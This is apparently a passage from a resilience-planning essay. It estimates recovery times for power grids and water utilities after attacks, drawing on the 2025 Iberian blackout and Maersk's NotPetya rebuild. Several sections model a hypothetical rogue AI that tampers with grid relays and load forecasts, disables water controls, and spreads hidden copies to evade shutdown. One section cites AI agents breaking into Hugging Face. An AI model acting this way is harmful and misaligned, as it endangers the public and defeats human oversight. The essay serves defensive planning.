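If the attack, or the attempt to stop it, has blacked out a region, power has to come back before most other repairs can start. *Enhancing Cyber-Resiliency of DER-based SmartGrid* (2023), a survey of research on cyberattacks against the grid, makes restoring power the first priority and says it should take hours.

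Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and controls before they can generate anything. Engineers get around this with a black start, which they carry out in stages. They first open breakers across the dead grid, so that the first generator won't have to supply everyone at once. They then start a plant that needs no outside power, often a hydroelectric one, where a battery or small diesel generator is enough to open the water gates. That plant sends electricity down a chosen route, called a cranking path, to a bigger station. As more stations start, engineers reconnect customers in blocks to keep supply and demand balanced. A generator slows down if demand exceeds what it can supply and speeds up if demand is too low, and either can make it shut off. This creates an "island", a small grid that works on its own. Finally, engineers join the islands,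 matching their voltages and the timing of their alternating currents before closing the breaker between them.

Spain and Portugal had to do this on 28 April 2025, after their mainland grids collapsed at 12:33. The times below come from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's grid operators, except the last, which comes from Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator.

| Local time | Time since the collapse | What happened |
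|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | A line from France carried power into Spain again |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | The link from Morocco followed |
| By about 13:30 | About 1 hour | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | 3.6 and 4.9 hours | Portugal's two black-start plants got going after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | 6 hours | A line from Spain began to help Portugal |
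| 00:22 | 11.8 hours | Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | 15.5 hours | Spain finished restoring its transmission grid |
| 07:00 | 18.5 hours | Spain was meeting 99.95 per cent of demand |

Both countries had help restoring power. Morocco said it had sent 900 megawatts, according to the BBC's *How Spain powered back to life from unprecedented national blackout*. Spain needed such help because black starts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, which engineers then had to power from neighbouring regions. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the official European investigation, also reports that telephones failed at local distributors and power stations, and that uncontrolled solar and wind power made some islands of the grid unstable.

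According to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*, ENTSO-E board chair Damian Cortinas said that doubling Spain's connections to other countries would not have made the recovery faster. But having no working neighbour at all would have slowed it. Portugal gives some idea of a restart without one, since it took more than three and a half hours to get its first plant going. If an attack had also blacked out France and Morocco, the Iberian restart could plausibly have taken days.

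### What a hostile AI would add

Cortinas also said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack. Spanish and Portuguese engineers could therefore trust their instruments, and nobody was trying to undo their work.

Operators normally manage a restart from a central control room, through a system that collects measurements and sends commands to substations. *SUGAR-R* (2019) proposes a way to restart a grid without that system, and notes that operators cannot assume it is available or secure after a cyberattack. The proposed software takes measurements at the substations and checks at each step whether the planned cranking path is still safe. Its designers tested it only in simulation. Utilities without such software would need people at the substations and a radio link to someone with a map.

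An AI could also tamper with the demand forecasts that engineers use to plan the order of reconnection. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) explains how false forecasts could lead engineers to reconnect more demand than their generators can supply. Engineers working by hand could guard against this by reconnecting smaller blocks of demand and watching the frequency, but the restart would be slower.

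Tampering with the relays that trip breakers would be harder to work around. An attacker could lower the relays' trip limits so that a line disconnects under a safe load. *Network Cascade Vulnerability using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2023) cites the December 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid as an example of interference with such devices. The changed settings would stay in the relays after the AI's servers had stopped, and engineers might discover them only when an island collapsed.

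Each time the grid collapses during a restart, operators must repeat part of the work. If a restart took 16 hours and the grid collapsed four times, each time just before the end, the fifth attempt would finish after 80 hours. A hospital with 96 hours of fuel would then have only 16 hours left. The batteries that operate substation breakers would probably have run down long before, so crews would have to bring generators. European investigators recommended that grid operators and important power stations have communications that work for at least 24 hours in a blackout. That is well over what the Iberian restart needed, but less than a third of the 80 hours in this example.

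Even so, a restart of three or four days adds little to a holding time of several weeks. A blackout is harmful because towns use up fuel and stored water quickly, and some may run out before anyone gets to their controllers.

### Rebuilding computers from clean copies

The best-known example of a fast rebuild is Maersk, the Danish shipping company. In June 2017 it lost most of its computers to NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). The trade publication CIO Dive reports that he would normally have expected this to take at least six months, and that the company's volume fell by only 20 per cent while it worked almost without computers.

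Snabe was describing his own company's success, and the systems around a reinstalled computer may still not be back to normal. But the speed is plausible because office PCs are so alike that staff can prepare one clean installation and copy it thousands of times. Rescuing the damaged machines would have been slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that Microsoft found a way to break NotPetya's encryption, but only one device at a time.

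Maersk also needed luck to recover. According to *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, a Business Knowledge blog post, it lost all but one of the servers that recorded who was allowed to use what on its network. The remaining server, in Ghana, reportedly survived because a power cut had taken it offline. A utility can get the same protection deliberately by keeping offline copies of its controller programs, which for a small plant fit on a memory stick in a safe.

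A water works has far fewer machines than Maersk, but its controllers may come from several manufacturers and need different tools. In a national attack, the bigger problem would be the wait for engineers. If 5,000 water utilities needed their controls rebuilt, and 500 teams of engineers could each rebuild one utility's controls in three days, the last utility would wait 30 days. With only 100 teams, it would wait 150 days. Maersk had a mild version of this problem. When its security chief called Microsoft, the head of the company told him that others had already made similar calls that day.

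### An AI in a few known data centres

Suppose a rogue AI is running in three data centres that its developer can identify, and it has left no copies elsewhere. On the first day it disables the automated controls of 2,300 water utilities, which then run by hand. The power grid still works.

In this example, people take nine days to identify the AI, which is how long OpenAI took to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They then take two days to decide and one to cut off the data centres. With 500 repair teams, restoring the utilities takes another 14 days, so the manual fallbacks must hold for 9 + 2 + 1 + 14 = 26 days. Only the nine-day figure comes from a real incident, and it rests on that one case.

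A holding time of 26 days is at the short end of CISA's planning target of weeks to months, and less than a third of Australia's three months. Some towns still could not hold out that long. A plant with a full 30-day store of treatment chemicals would last without a delivery, but one that was about to reorder, with ten days left, would run out before the authorities had decided to act.

### An AI on servers in many countries

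Now suppose the AI has 1,000 copies on rented and hijacked servers in a dozen countries and has disabled 5,000 utilities. Identifying it still takes nine days. Governments need ten days to agree and a week to get the known servers disconnected. Restoring the utilities takes 30 days.

The search for surviving copies takes longest. Suppose investigators sweep the world's servers every ten days, and each sweep finds 90 per cent of those left. The first sweep leaves 100 copies, the second 10 and the third one. After five sweeps, or 50 days, the expected number is 0.01, which means roughly a 1 per cent chance that any copy remains. If the authorities wait until then to allow repairs, the total is 9 + 10 + 7 + 50 + 30 = 106 days.

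| Stage | Known data centres | Many countries | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the AI | 9 days | 9 days | Observed once, at Hugging Face |
| Decide | 2 days | 10 days | Assumed |
| Carry out the cuts | 1 day | 7 days | Assumed |
| Find remaining copies | None | 50 days | Assumed: 1,000 copies, 90 per cent found every ten days |
| Restore trusted service | 14 days | 30 days | Assumed: 500 teams, three days per utility |
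| Overlap between stages | None | None | Assumed |
| Total | 26 days | 106 days | |

This is about two weeks more than Australia's three-month target, but still within what CISA might mean by "months". It probably understates how long the search would take, because copies that escape one sweep are likely to be better hidden, so later sweeps would find a smaller share. The example also assumes that the AI can't make new copies. If the survivors multiplied fivefold between sweeps, investigators would need 15 sweeps, or 150 days, to reach the same confidence. If they multiplied tenfold, each sweep would only undo the growth since the last one, and the search would never end.

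### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Known data centres | Many countries |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26 days | 106 days |
| Identifying the AI takes 8 weeks | 73 days | 153 days |
| Deciding takes 30 days | 54 days | 126 days |
| The cuts take three times as long | 28 days | 120 days |
| Each sweep finds half the copies, not 90 per cent | 26 days | 226 days |
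| There are 100 repair teams, not 500 | 81 days | 226 days |
| Repairs start on the first day | 14 days | 76 days |
| Normal service can resume before the search ends | 26 days | 56 days |

With the AI in known data centres, a shortage of repair teams adds the most time, 55 days. Slow identification adds almost as much, assuming it takes eight weeks. That is the longest OpenAI could have taken to find the Medicare break-in, and it is probably too pessimistic for an attack that stops thousands of water systems.

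If the AI has spread to many countries, a poor search and a shortage of repair teams each add 120 days. Governments can do more about the shortage, because they can count their engineers and train more before an attack, but they can't find out beforehand how well an AI would hide. They can also avoid making towns wait for the search, if Gruetzemacher is right that recovery can begin while the AI is only contained. The total then no longer includes the search and falls from 106 days to 56, or to 30 if repairs also start on the first day.

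Starting repairs early is therefore one of the easiest ways to shorten the holding time, and Braham did it without waiting to learn who had attacked. A crew that starts early may, however, rebuild a controller with the same weakness the AI used to get in. Keeping the rebuilt controller off outside networks greatly reduces that risk, but it doesn't help if the AI got in through a contractor's laptop that the crew then uses for the repair.

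The example also exaggerates how long people would have to turn valves by hand. If repairs start on the first day in 5,000 towns, half the towns have working controllers again within about 15 days and all of them within 30. The towns would spend the rest of the 76 days in isolation, with computers running the pumps and staff doing only the work that used to need an outside connection. The order of repairs would then matter, because a city with dozens of pumping stations would need a team in the first week, while a small town with one well and a float switch could wait until the end.

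How long the cuts take seems to matter least. When the AI is in known data centres, taking three days over them instead of one adds only two days, provided the AI stays there. If it used those two days to copy itself to servers abroad and attack more utilities, the country could have to hold out for 106 days instead of 28, as in the other column of the table. Quick cuts, and quick decisions before them, are valuable mainly because they could prevent this.

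### When copies remain for good

If the AI has left inactive copies on ordinary disks, or if anyone can download its weights, the search for copies can never be finished, so the holding time needed for permanent safety has no end. The holding time for a single attack can still be finite. A town would need fallbacks that last through each attack and enough time between attacks to recover.

Suppose a town must hold out for 26 days in each attack, as with the known data centres. If it can hold for 90 days, it could survive three such attacks in a row without restocking, but not a fourth. If we also assume, as in the earlier example of repeated attacks, that it regains one day of endurance for every two days of normal service, it would need 52 days to recover fully from one attack.

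If the next attack always came after 40 days, the town would lose 26 days of endurance in each attack and regain only 20 before the next. Its endurance would shrink by six days per cycle, from 90 to 84 to 78, and would run out during the twelfth attack, after about two years. If it doubled its stocks to 180 days, it would last until the twenty-seventh attack. If it kept its original stocks but regained two days of endurance for every three of normal service, it would recover nearly 27 days between attacks and could go on indefinitely.

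To withstand repeated attacks, a utility therefore needs a target for how quickly it can recover, such as being ready again within 40 days, as well as a target for how long it can hold out. Recovery takes as long as its slowest part. A lorry can refill a chlorine tank in an afternoon, but a replacement pump may take months to arrive, and two people who have worked 84-hour weeks will need more than a weekend off before they can do it again.

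Later attacks might be shorter than the first. If people recognised the AI in one day, and already had clean copies and trained teams that could restore service in seven, the 26 days would fall to 11. At the original rate of two days of recovery for each day of the attack, the town would need 22 days to recover, so attacks 40 days apart would no longer wear it down. The AI might respond by attacking utilities that had never practised.

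Restocking could be slower than any of these examples if many places were recovering at once. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days, even in one region, could cause enormous shocks to supply chains. A town might have its pumps and controllers working again but still wait weeks for chlorine because the factory that makes it was also recovering. A second attack would be most dangerous during that wait, when the town would be running normally but with almost nothing in reserve.
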